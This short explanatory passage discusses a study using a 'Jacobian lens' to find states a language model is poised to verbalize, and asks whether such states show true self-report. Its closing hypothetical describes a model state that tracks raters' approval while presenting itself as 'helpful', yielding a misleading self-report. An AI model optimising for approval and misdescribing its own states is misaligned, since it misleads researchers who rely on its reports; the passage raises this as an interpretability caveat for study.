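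According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers looked for concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) The states it finds make up what the team calls the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers.

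The study supports the causal part of self-report by identifying states that can influence what a model says. But a state can do this without the model reporting that it has the state. For example, a state that makes a model likely to write "dust" need not make it write that it is *thinking* about dust.

The method also leaves open whether the model understands what its states are about. Researchers using the lens interpret a state by the words it tends to produce, taken in their ordinary sense. Suppose a state tracked raters' approval but usually led the model to write "helpful." Researchers would take the state to be about helpfulness, and the model would report the same. To find the mistake, researchers would need to see what the state does when raters would not approve of the helpful answer.
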